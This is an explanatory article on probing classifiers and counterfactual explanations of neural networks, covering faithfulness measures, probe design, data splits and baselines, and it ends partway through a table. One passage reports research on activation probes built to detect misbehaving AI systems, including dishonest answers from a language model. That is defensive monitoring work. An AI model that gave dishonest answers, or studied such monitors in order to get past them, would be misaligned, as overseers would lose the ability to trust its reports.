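# Probing and counterfactual explanations of deep networks

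## What probes and counterfactual explanations are, and what makes an explanation faithful

Probing and counterfactual explanation are two methods for explaining what a trained neural network does. To probe a network, a researcher trains a small separate classifier to predict some property from the numbers the network computes internally. A counterfactual explanation describes a minimal change to the input that would flip the network's output. Both methods took their present form in machine learning between 2015 and 2017, and researchers have applied them to image classifiers, language models and credit decisions.

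### Layers, activations and decision boundaries

A neural network is a function made up of simpler functions, called layers, applied in sequence. Its input, such as an image, a text or a loan application, is represented as a list of numbers. The first layer computes weighted sums of these numbers using weights learned in training, applies a simple non-linear function to the results, and passes the new list to the second layer, which does the same with its own weights. The list of numbers that a layer computes for a given input is called the activation at that layer. In a language model, each layer computes one such list for every token (a word or piece of a word), so an activation belongs to a layer and a token position.

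In a classifier, the last layer turns the final activation into one score for each possible answer, such as "approve" and "refuse". A function called softmax usually converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and the answer with the highest probability is the output. Training adjusts the weights so that outputs match the labels in the training data, but nobody decides in advance what the activations in the middle layers should represent.

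Each input to a classifier can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. The classifier divides that space into regions, one or more for each answer, and the decision boundary is the surface where two answers tie for the highest score. In a network with many layers, this surface can bend in complicated ways, but it is much simpler in a linear classifier, which only weights its inputs and adds them up. *What's in an Embedding?* (Köhn, 2015) proves that a linear classifier that picks the highest-scoring class gives each class a single convex region, so the straight line between any two points in a class stays within that class. A linear probe draws a simple boundary of this kind through the activations at one layer, while a counterfactual explanation identifies a small change to the input that crosses the network's own boundary.

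### Probes

Belinkov's critical review *Probing Classifiers* uses f for the original network, which maps an input x to an output, and f_l(x) for the activation at layer l. The probe g maps f_l(x) to a prediction of some property z. In Belinkov's example, f is a sentiment model, which labels a text as positive or negative, and z is the part of speech of each word. The researcher runs texts through f, records the activations, and trains g on them to tell nouns from verbs and adjectives while the weights of f stay fixed. If g then labels words in new texts better than chance, part of speech is decodable from layer l. Belinkov points out that the probe's score depends on the original network, the probe, and the data used to train each.

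The simplest common probe is the linear classifier g(h) = softmax(Wh + b), where h is the activation and W and b are weights that the researcher fits. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the word "probe" for such classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compare probes to thermometers placed throughout a system, which take readings without affecting it. They fitted probes at different depths of ResNet-50, a network trained to sort photographs into the classes of the ImageNet dataset, and had each probe predict the same classes. The probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% on the raw input to 31% at the last layer probed.

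This result is consistent with the data processing inequality, which implies that a layer can lose information about the image but never add any. The raw pixels therefore contain at least as much information about the class as any later activation. Alain and Bengio explain that depth instead makes the class easier for a linear classifier to extract. Similarly, a person shown a picture of a lion as a page of hexadecimal code has all the information in the picture but could not quickly recognize the lion. "Decodable" is therefore always relative to a kind of probe, and a linear probe's failure does not show that the information is absent.

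Belinkov traces the method to two 2015 papers on word vectors, the fixed lists of numbers that earlier language systems used to represent words. Köhn trained linear classifiers on vectors for words in seven languages to predict grammatical properties such as part of speech, case, gender and tense. The classifiers were most accurate on part of speech, at about 94% for one common type of vector. Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, predicted facts about countries and cities from the vectors for their names. On yes-or-no facts about countries, such as membership of an organisation, their classifier reached 90% accuracy, against 86% for always guessing the more common answer. A year later, Shi, Padhi and Knight, in *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?*, searched the hidden states of a translation network (its activations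 as it reads a sentence) for syntax that the network had picked up as a by-product of learning to translate.

### Counterfactual explanations

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000, but would have approved it at £45,000. Stating both facts gives a counterfactual explanation of the refusal. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give this example in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They wanted people subject to automated decisions to be able to understand a decision, contest it, and find out what to change to get a better one. In their general form, the model returned score p because certain variables had the values v1, v2 and so on, and it would have returned p′ if those variables had been v1′, v2′ and so on, with all other variables constant. The ideal explanation changes the values as little as possible, and they treat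 finding it as an optimisation problem. They also allow several explanations of one decision, since an applicant may find it easier to change something other than income.

The idea of a smallest change has roots in philosophy. Hume wrote in 1748 that a cause is something without which its effect would never have existed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), neither Hume nor the empiricists who followed developed this thought, largely because nobody had a clear account of what makes a statement about an unrealised possibility true. Lewis gave such an account in *Causation* (1973). He compares possible worlds, meaning complete ways things might have been, by how closely they resemble the actual world. "If A were so, C would be so" is true when some world with both A and C is closer to ours than any world with A and without C,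 or, trivially, when A is impossible. Such statements can express how one thing depends on another. For example, if a barometer works, its reading depends on the air pressure in the sense that, for each pressure the air might have had, the barometer would have shown the corresponding reading.

Lewis left the measure of closeness deliberately vague, but a program that searches for counterfactuals needs a stated distance between inputs. The choice of distance affects which change counts as the smallest. Wachter and colleagues do not prescribe a distance, and argue that the right choice varies from case to case. Their counterfactuals describe what a belief or a model's decision depends on, which is narrower than causation in the world. In one of their illustrations, someone believes a person is trustworthy because that person is a Capricorn. It can be true that the believer would not hold this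 belief if the person had another star sign, even though star signs have nothing to do with trustworthiness. Likewise, the loan explanation is true of the bank's model, and would remain true even if income had no bearing on whether applicants repay.

Philosophers have since found that a simple counterfactual test misses some causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which two assassins target a dictator. The first shoots and kills him, so the second, who would otherwise have fired, holds back. The first assassin's act caused the death, but the dictator would have died even without it. Lewis's answer was to trace the chain of events in between: the death depends on the bullet in flight, and the bullet depends on the first assassin. Similarly, changing one feature in a classifier can leave the output unchanged because another feature would have produced it anyway.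 A researcher has to look inside the network to trace the steps in between.

Counterfactual explanations describe a network's input-output behaviour, while probes examine its activations. Wachter and colleagues say that a counterfactual describes how a decision depends on external facts, and contrast this with explanations that try to convey a model's internal logic. If two networks gave the same output for every possible input, every counterfactual explanation of one would also be true of the other, even if their activations had nothing in common. A probe might distinguish the two networks. However, a probe can also find a property in the activations that has no influence on the output, whereas a counterfactual directly concerns the output.

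### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, draw a distinction that researchers commonly use to judge explanations. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects how the model arrives at its prediction, and plausible to the degree that people find it convincing. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful at all. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce convincing explanations of another model's decisions, but nothing in its training ties them to what that model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, because the judge acts on it.

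Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's ratings of an explanation measure its plausibility rather than its faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. They also object to testing whether an explanation helps people make better decisions. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the model more when they saw highlighted words than highlighted punctuation, and so make better decisions, although the highlights have no connection with how the model works.

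Faithfulness is also hard to test because nobody has direct access to a "reasoning process" to compare an explanation with. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests rely on assumptions instead, one of which is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under that assumption, a method that explains two identically behaving models differently is unfaithful. The assumption suits counterfactual explanations but fits probing badly, because the usual reason for looking inside a network is that the same behaviour could arise in more than one way. Jacovi and Goldberg leave open whether the assumption is sound, but they argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simplifies, so someone who looks hard enough will always find inputs on which it is wrong. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model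 and task, or for a particular range of inputs.

Even when faithfulness is treated as a matter of degree, it has to be measured, and the measures in use can contradict one another. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares three standard measures. They apply to feature attributions, which give each input feature a number for its importance, and to rationales, which pick out the important features. Here s(x) is the score the model gives to the answer being explained.

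- Infidelity measures how badly the importance numbers predict what happens to s(x) when someone perturbs the input. It is the average squared gap between the predicted and the actual change, so lower is better.
- Sufficiency is the drop in s(x) when only the selected features remain. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness is the drop in s(x) when the selected features are gone and the rest remain. Higher is better.

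Shanklin and colleagues build a model with four features whose score is 20 when all four are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They then assess three attributions, taking the two highest-ranked features of each as its rationale.

| Importance given to features 1, 2, 3, 4 | Rationale | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
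|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each measure ranks a different explanation first, so any two measures rank at least one pair of explanations in opposite order. The first attribution predicts every single-feature change exactly, but its rationale does worst on sufficiency because features 1 and 2 alone give a score of only 1. The measures disagree even though the scores are calculated correctly. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" leaves open what an explanation is supposed to mean. A rationale might mean that the output depends on these features, or that these features are enough to produce it. An evaluator has to decide which meaning is intended before choosing a measure.

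Their credit example shows how the choice can change the reasons an applicant is given. A US lender that refuses an applicant must state its principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method that splits joint effects evenly assigns 2 to each of the paired factors, so a notice with room for two reasons names the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either of the paired factors alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. But testing one change at a time misses both faults when either is enough to trigger a penalty, because correcting only one changes nothing. Shanklin and colleagues analyze only attributions and rationales, and say a similar analysis may extend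 to counterfactual explanations.

### Four claims of rising strength

A single counterfactual explanation states that a specific change to a specific input would change the model's output to a specific alternative. Anyone who can run the model can check this. Probing results are less definite, because researchers often report that a model "encodes" a property, which can mean any of four claims, each stronger than the last.

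1. The property is decodable from the activations.
2. The probe reads that property, and not a confound, meaning some other property that goes along with it in the training data.
3. The network uses the property, so that altering this information inside the network changes the output.
4. This is how the network reaches its output.

High accuracy on new data is, by itself, evidence only that a property can be decoded. Confounds appeared in the first probing studies. Gupta and colleagues found that they could predict countries' telephone calling codes well from word vectors. These codes look arbitrary but follow geography, with those beginning with 2 in Africa and those beginning with 4 in western and northern Europe. The vectors carry much information about where a country is, and the classifier could have relied on that. It did worse than a baseline that always guessed the average when predicting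 the numeric country codes of the International Organization for Standardization, which run roughly in alphabetical order. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the linguistic example of a part-of-speech probe that may be detecting how frequent a word is.

A probe can find information that the network does not use, because the probe and the network's later layers read the same activations independently. Belinkov notes that early work largely assumed that the network uses what a probe finds. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports many features that a probe relies on but that can change without affecting the model's behaviour.

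Fully explaining how a network reaches its output takes more than showing that it uses some piece of information. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes this difference as the gap between existence and uniqueness. If intervening on part of a network flips a behaviour, the experiment shows that at least one such part exists. Calling that part "the mechanism" implies that there is no other, which the experiment has not ruled out. In the sentiment model, removing part-of-speech information from the activations might turn some positive verdicts negative, which would be good evidence that the model uses part of speech. The model could still reach most of its verdicts another way, for instance by individually recognising a handful of strongly worded adjectives.

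## Training a probe

Even the weakest of these four claims, that a property is decodable, depends on the researcher's choices in training the probe, such as which activations to read and how to divide the data. A poor choice can make a property look absent when it is present, or make a probe look more accurate than it is.

### Property and labels

A probing study starts with a property and a set of inputs labelled for it. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) asked whether language models represent truth, which they narrowed to whether a factual statement is true or false. They filled templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" with correct and incorrect names, so the names determine each label. They also kept to facts that the models had very likely learned, since a probe might otherwise fail only because the model hadn't learned the geography. In *Activation Probes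 Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) dealt with the same problem by having the language model Gemma-2-9b classify each email in a dataset as spam or not, then dropping the emails it got wrong.

Labels can also come from the model's own behaviour. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before answering a multiple-choice question. They labelled every point in the reasoning with the model's final answer, whether or not it was correct. Their probe therefore predicts that answer, and its accuracy does not show whether the model knows the correct one.

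### Collecting activations

The next step is to save the network's activations for every input, which is difficult when layers are large. In the image classifier Inception v3, the first few layers each compute a few million numbers per image. Alain and Bengio found that a single probe on such a layer would take up gigabytes, so they fitted probes to a fixed random subset of the numbers. This also helps prevent overfitting, because a probe with enough weights can fit even random labels.

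Researchers often centre the activations by subtracting their average. In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) subtracted a separate average for each token, so that a probe applied at the end of a sentence could not rely on whether it ended in a full stop or a question mark.

Small mistakes at this stage can change the conclusion. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a probe on the model Mistral-7B that scored an AUROC of 0.534. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The code that prepared the text had inserted the beginning-of-text marker twice, and removing the duplicate changed both the score and the choice of layer.

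### Layer and token position

The oldest way to choose a layer is to train a probe at every one. Alain and Bengio did this for ResNet-50 and for a small network that recognises handwritten digits. In the small network, they placed a probe before and after each step of the computation and trained it to predict the digit. Once the network was trained, the probes' error fell at almost every step. But the error also fell with depth, from 8% to 2%, when the network's weights were still random. Random transformations of an image can make digits easier for a linear classifier to separate, so a property can become more decodable with depth even if the network has learned nothing about it.

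For text, the researcher must choose a token position as well as a layer. Marks and Tegmark narrowed the options by swapping activations between a run on a true statement and a run on a false one, and checking which swaps changed the model's true-or-false output. Swaps at the end of the statement were among those that did. Marks and Tegmark probed at the closing punctuation mark because activations at the last word sometimes grouped by the word itself, so that all statements ending in "China" were grouped together whether they were true or false.

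*Model Internals Speak Volumes* (Dimofte, Bau and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to find good layers and positions without any labels. Two language models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, steered an agent through a grid with walls and wrote out their reasoning before each move. The probes predicted the model's currently preferred move from the activation at a single token of the reasoning. To label a token, Dimofte and colleagues cut off the reasoning there, forced the model to answer, and recorded whether it chose up, down, left or right.

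They chose positions with a tool called the Jacobian lens. It estimates how a small change to an activation a at layer l would change the network's final layer, averaged over many inputs, and writes this as a matrix J_l. Multiplying a by J_l gives an approximate final-layer activation, and the network's own output step, W_U followed by softmax, converts this into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. The "loudness" of a position is the log of the total probability on a list of tokens related to the property:

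loudness(a) = log Σ softmax(W_U J_l a)_v, summed over the tokens v in the list.

The list of direction tokens for GPT-OSS-20B had 446 entries, including "left", "right" and their translations. Dimofte and colleagues picked the layer with the highest average loudness, then the loudest positions in each piece of reasoning (20 for GPT-OSS-20B and 60 for Qwen). The table gives the balanced accuracy of linear probes at that layer. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the four moves, so chance is 0.25.

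| Model | Positions used in training | Accuracy on selected positions | Accuracy on random positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Selected | 0.800 | 0.609 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Random | 0.751 | 0.655 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Selected | 0.503 | 0.320 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Random | 0.432 | 0.347 |

Even the probes trained on random positions did better on the selected ones, so the advantage comes from the positions and not just from the training data. A researcher who tested Qwen only at random positions might have concluded that its activations contain almost no information about the next move.

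The choice of layer affected accuracy less than the choice of position. In GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy barely changed between layers 11 and 20, and the best layer beat the loudest one by less than 0.02. Selected positions beat random ones by 0.12 to 0.16 at every layer tested. Choosing the loudest layer was not clearly better than following the usual rule of thumb and choosing a middle one.

Accuracy still rose with loudness after Dimofte and colleagues removed every direction word and the two tokens on either side of it, so the trend does not come only from positions where the model writes "left" or "right". The lens does not decode the move by itself. In GPT-OSS-20B, the move with the highest lens probability was correct only 27% of the time. The evidence comes from one environment and one property. The probes decoded a second property, the contents of the grid's cells, poorly at all positions,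 so it could not serve as a further test.

### Linear probes

With two classes, the softmax probe introduced earlier reduces to logistic regression:

p(h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Here h is the activation, and the function σ turns any number into a probability. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, fitted w and b by minimising

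−(1/N) Σ [y_i log p(h_i) + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p(h_i))] + α‖w‖²,

where y_i is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one. The sum penalises confident wrong predictions most heavily. The last term discourages large weights, and the researcher sets its strength α. The problem is convex, so the fitting procedure cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

A mass-mean probe needs no fitting procedure. Its direction θ is the average activation of the positive examples minus the average activation of the negative ones:

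θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, and p(h) = σ(θ·h), with centred activations.

Suppose a layer computes only two numbers for each statement, and the table below gives these activations for four true and four false statements. The activations average (2, 0) for the true statements and (−2, 0) for the false ones, so θ = (4, 0). The probe labels a statement "true" when θ·h is positive.

| Statement | Activation h | Score θ·h | Corrected score |
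|---|---|---|---|
| True | (5, 3) | 20 | 5.8 |
| True | (3, −1) | 12 | 8.4 |
| True | (1, 1) | 4 | 0.4 |
| True | (−1, −3) | −4 | 3.1 |
| False | (1, 3) | 4 | −3.1 |
| False | (−1, −1) | −4 | −0.4 |
| False | (−3, 1) | −12 | −8.4 |
| False | (−5, −3) | −20 | −5.8 |

The plain score classifies six of the eight statements correctly. It misclassifies (−1, −3) and (1, 3) because some other feature, perhaps sentence length, moves both numbers up or down together and puts these two statements on the wrong side. Marks and Tegmark correct for this by scoring with θᵀΣ⁻¹h, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations after subtracting each class's average. In the example, Σ has 5 on the diagonal and 4 elsewhere, which gives Σ⁻¹θ ≈ (2.2, −1.8). The negative weight on the second number cancels most of the shared movement, so the corrected score classifies all eight statements correctly.

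The corrected probe is the same as linear discriminant analysis, which Fisher introduced in 1936. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds the corrected direction when data are unlimited and the two classes have equal covariance. They use the correction only when the test data resemble the training data, because the interfering feature may behave differently in other data. They regard the plain difference θ as a better guess at the direction in which the network represents truth, even when the corrected direction separates the classes better. In the larger of the LLaMA-2 models they studied, mass-mean probes transferred to new kinds of statement about as well as logistic regression.

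### Multilayer and attention probes

A linear probe can't detect some properties that are present in an activation. Suppose a network stores whether the subject is plural along one direction and whether the verb is plural along another. No weighted sum of the two values separates the cases where they match from the cases where they don't. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) can separate them because it has at least one non-linear layer between the activation and the prediction. Dimofte and colleagues trained MLP probes with 1,024 hidden units alongside their linear ones, and accuracy on the selected positions in GPT-OSS-20B rose from 0.80 to 0.86. However, a more powerful probe may compute the property itself instead of finding it in the activation, which control tasks are meant to detect. Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be, so Dimofte and colleagues report both kinds.

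A property can also be spread over a text, with no single position that always holds it. An attention probe handles this by reading all the tokens at once. It learns two vectors, θ_q and θ_v, and computes

score = Σ a_s (θ_v·h_s), with weights a = softmax(θ_q·h_1, …, θ_q·h_S),

where h_s is the activation at token s of S. The vector θ_q determines how much each token counts, and θ_v reads the property off each token.

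Boppana and colleagues needed an attention probe to predict the final answer of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, from its unfinished reasoning. On questions with four options, the best attention probe reached 88% accuracy averaged over all points in the reasoning. The best linear probe on single tokens reached 32%, close to the 28% that an attention probe reached when trained on random labels. The researchers conclude that the model updates its current answer only at particular tokens, rather than storing it at every token.

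Attention probes can take a lot of compute to train on long texts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports a test error of 2.38% for an attention probe trained on long inputs, which increased the compute needed for training 22-fold. A different design, trained only on short inputs, had a test error of 2.53%. Ordinary attention probes did very well on public datasets whose training and test texts were similar.

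### A probe for syntax trees

A probe can output something other than a class. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) looked for whole syntax trees in the activations of two language models, ELMo and BERT. A syntax tree links each word to the word it depends on, and the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post on the work, gives the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food". The words "store" and "was" are next to each other in the sentence but four links apart in the tree, while "chef" and "was" are one link apart.

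The probe is a matrix B that defines a squared distance between the activations of words i and j:

d_B(h_i, h_j)² = (B(h_i − h_j))ᵀ(B(h_i − h_j)).

Hewitt and Manning fitted B so that these values came as close as possible to the tree distances in a collection of news text with hand-checked trees. For a new sentence, they computed the distance between every pair of words and connected all the words using the set of links with the smallest total distance. With the best BERT layer, 82.5% of the links matched the hand-checked trees, compared with 77.0% for ELMo's first layer. Linking each word to the next gives 48.9%. ELMo's first layer with random weights gave 59.8%, so much of the result comes from the network's training.

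Hewitt and Manning also found that the linear transformation B could reduce the activations from 768 or 1,024 dimensions to 64 or 128 without losing accuracy. This suggests that syntax takes up a small part of the activation space. They acknowledge that a deep network trained as a probe would recover more of the trees, but they kept the probe simple to test whether one linear transformation makes distances between activations match distances in the tree for every pair of words.

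### Splitting the data

A probe should be scored on inputs that weren't used to train it. Marks and Tegmark, for example, train on a random 80% of a dataset and test on the rest. A researcher who also uses scores to choose a layer or set α needs a third portion of the data, because the layer that scores best on the test data will look slightly better than it is. Boppana and colleagues report the test accuracy of the best layer, so 88% may be slightly too high, but they chose their linear probe's layer the same way, so this doesn't explain the gap between the two.

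A random split between training and test data can overstate a probe's performance when examples are related. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) trained MLP probes to predict whether a language model would answer questions about scientists correctly. Compared with a random split, keeping all questions about the same person on one side of the split lowered the AUROC from 0.904 to 0.765 for Llama, from 0.867 to 0.681 for Mistral, and from 0.863 to 0.713 for Qwen. Much of the probes' apparent skill came from recognising people who appeared in the training data.

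Leaks can also lower a score. The dataset in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* consists of pairs of almost identical texts with opposite labels. If one text is in the training data and the other is in the test data, a probe that has memorised the first will get the second wrong. Accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, well below chance, and rose to 0.56 when both texts in each pair were kept on the same side of the split. The best layer reached about 0.88, and a researcher who chose layers by their scores on the leaky split could easily have missed it.

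*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) guards against both problems. Its sentences combine 340 contexts, such as a profession in a particular sentence frame, with paired terms such as "man" and "woman". No context appears in both the training and test data, and both members of a pair are always in the same split.

### Scores

Accuracy is easy to read but can mislead when one class is much more common, since always guessing that class scores well. Balanced accuracy and AUROC both avoid this problem, and AUROC also needs no threshold for calling a case positive. AUROC is the fraction of all pairs of one positive and one negative example in which the positive example scores higher, with each tie counted as ½. In the two-dimensional example above, the plain mass-mean score has an accuracy of 0.75 but an AUROC of 14/16, or 0.875, because the probe ranks most true statements above most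 false ones even though it puts some statements on the wrong side of zero.

For a probe meant to detect rare events, recall at a fixed false-positive rate is more informative. This is the share of positive cases the probe catches when its threshold is high enough to flag only, say, 1% of negative ones. Even 1% can be too many. If one text in 10,000 is a real case, the probe would raise about 10,000 false alarms per million texts and catch at most 100 real cases.

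### How many examples a probe needs

Probes for rare events are also hard to train. Tyagi and Heimersheim studied this problem with a view to detecting misbehaving AI systems, where there may be thousands of examples of normal behaviour and only a handful of misbehaviour. They trained 13 kinds of probe on two tasks, detecting spam from the activations of Gemma-2-9b and detecting dishonest answers from those of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

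With only 1 to 10 positive examples, using all the available negative ones (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty) worked better than matching the number of positives. It raised the AUROC of the five best kinds of probe by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the gains fell to 0.000 and 0.007. Doubling the number of positive examples with ones written by another language model helped about as much as doubling it with real ones, but adding 10 or 20 times as many made the probes worse, apparently because they began to learn the style of the artificial examples.

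These results compare ways of using a few examples and do not establish a minimum number that works in general. A probe trained on a handful of cases may work well on similar cases and still miss new ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim point out that spam is an easy concept for a modern language model. When they tested the spam probes on text messages instead of emails, the extra negative examples raised AUROC by only 0.012 and lowered recall at a 1% false-positive rate by 0.031.

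### What probes find: the case of grammaticality

Two studies from 2026 used these methods to test whether current language models represent the difference between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Earlier work mostly compared the probabilities that a model assigns to two versions of a sentence, but probability also depends on how common the words are and how plausible the meaning is.

Wang and colleagues took 50,000 sentences from news text and books and corrupted each one by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring words. They then trained logistic-regression probes on activations at the last token to tell the originals from the corrupted versions, in six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Probes on middle layers generally worked best. They tested the probes on three sets of sentences written or collected by linguists, which contain much subtler errors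 than random shuffling produces. Overall, the probes separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the models' own probabilities did. They were worse than the probabilities at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, which is desirable in a probe for grammar.

Li and Kim tested more models with a simpler probe. They fitted mass-mean probes to the last layer of 25 models, from 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They counted a probe as successful if its accuracy was significantly higher than that of probes with shuffled labels, and by at least five percentage points. In one experiment, they fitted the probes to example sentences from the linguistics literature and tested them on BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 datasets of sentence pairs, each targeting a particular rule. The share of datasets on which the probe succeeded ranged from 13% for the smallest model to 94%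 for Qwen3-14B.

To see whether the probes had learned grammaticality or only particular rules, Li and Kim fitted a probe to each of 40 BLiMP datasets and tested it on all 40. For example, a probe fitted to errors in verb agreement might be tested on sentences with a misplaced "any" or "ever". Transfer was broad. For activations at the end of the sentence, leaving out tests on the same phenomenon lowered the share of successful probes by only about 2 percentage points on average. Accuracy was still about 7 percentage points higher within a phenomenon than across phenomena, so part of what the probes learn is specific. The probes also detected an error at the word where it occurs, such as "likes" in "These dogs likes", but not at the word before.

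The probes seem to measure something other than probability. Li and Kim trained some of them on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. This should have greatly reduced the accuracy of any probe that relied on probability, but average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. Wang and colleagues found only weak to moderate correlations, from 0.09 to 0.47, between their probes' scores and the models' probabilities.

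Li and Kim's standard for success is low, however. The five models with the strongest results averaged 67% accuracy on English, where guessing gives 50%. Li and Kim did not search for the best layer, which probably lowered accuracy somewhat. Their results are therefore better evidence that these models contain a general signal for grammaticality than that this signal can be used to judge individual sentences.

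Probes transferred less evenly between languages. Wang and colleagues' English-trained probe on Gemma-2-9B reached an AUROC of 0.83 on Swedish, against 0.66 for the model's probabilities, but only 0.67 on Chinese, against 0.58. Probes trained on other languages transferred less well than those trained on English. Li and Kim tested English-trained probes on five other languages. In the Llama models, whose developers had deliberately included multilingual text in the training data, these probes succeeded almost as often as probes trained on those languages. Their success rate dropped sharply in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B.

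## Checking that the information comes from the network and not from the probe

A probe's accuracy means very little without a comparison. Belinkov gives the example of a probe that labels 87.8% of new cases correctly. That score could reflect something the network learned, something any classifier could pick up from the text, or something the probe memorised from its training labels.

### Baselines and upper bounds

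A probe should at least beat the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. If that accuracy is 86%, a probe that scores 87.8% is barely better, but with 20 equally common classes, guessing scores only 5% and 87.8% is high.

A probe's accuracy on an untrained network, with the same layers but random weights, is a stricter baseline. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained linear probes to predict each word's part of speech from ELMo's activations. The probes reached 97.2% accuracy on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, compared with 96.3% on an untrained network that took ELMo's word vectors as input. Those vectors already contain much of the information about part of speech, and the random layers preserve much of it.

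*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares this problem with a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for testing many regions at once. In the paper's similar example with BERT, a simple probe predicts the sentiment of film reviews with some success from the model's activations, even though its weights are entirely random. The paper recommends a formal test of whether a probe does better on the trained network than on randomised copies of it. For probing, this test removed some false findings and made others much smaller. Randomising one block of layers at a time can also show which part of the network a result depends on.

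A third kind of baseline is a classifier that uses only the text. A common choice is TF-IDF, which represents a text by its words and gives less weight to words that occur in many texts. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) sorts questions into six levels by the kind of thinking they require, and TF-IDF reached 73% accuracy, against 16.7% for guessing. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), probes generally beat text-only classifiers at identifying steps in a model's written reasoning, but the text-only classifier did slightly better on steps that break a problem into parts, because models word these steps in stereotyped ways. Activations add more when meaning depends on how words combine, as in "not bad". *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.97 for sentiment with a method that reads activations, against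 0.83 for TF-IDF.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both a majority-class baseline and a text-only classifier. The paper reports the probe's margin over the stronger of the two.

It also helps to know the highest score a probe could reasonably reach. In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) estimated upper bounds for ten properties of sentences. Where the labels came from an automatic parser, they checked 200 by hand and used the share that were correct as the bound. For swapped words, they asked people to judge the sentences. The table shows four of the properties, with accuracies in percent.

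| Property | Majority class | Words only (TF-IDF) | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | 0.5 | 97.8 | 100 |
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 77.7 | 85.0 |
| Singular or plural subject | 50.0 | 68.9 | 88.0 |
| Whether two neighbouring words are swapped | 50.0 | 49.5 | 98.0 |

An accuracy of 87.8% would be poor for the first property, since using only a list of the words gives a higher accuracy. For tense, it would be above the estimated upper bound, which might mean that the probe had learned some of the parser's mistakes. For swapped words, it would be a strong result that word counts could not explain. The words-only score for tense is high even though no target verb form appears in both the training and test data. Other verbs indicate the tense, since the main verb's tense is also the most common tense in the sentence in 95.2% of the test sentences.

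### Control tasks and selectivity

None of these comparisons directly measures how much a probe can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to do this. The procedure for part of speech is as follows.

1. List every distinct word in the dataset.
2. Draw a random tag for each word from the 45 tags in the real task, with common tags more likely.
3. Label every occurrence of the word with its random tag, whatever the context. If "run" draws "adverb", it is an adverb everywhere.
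4. Train a probe of the same design, on the same activations, to predict the random tags.
5. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

The random tags are unrelated to language, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo's first layer with about 40,000 sentences and got these results, in percent.

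| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
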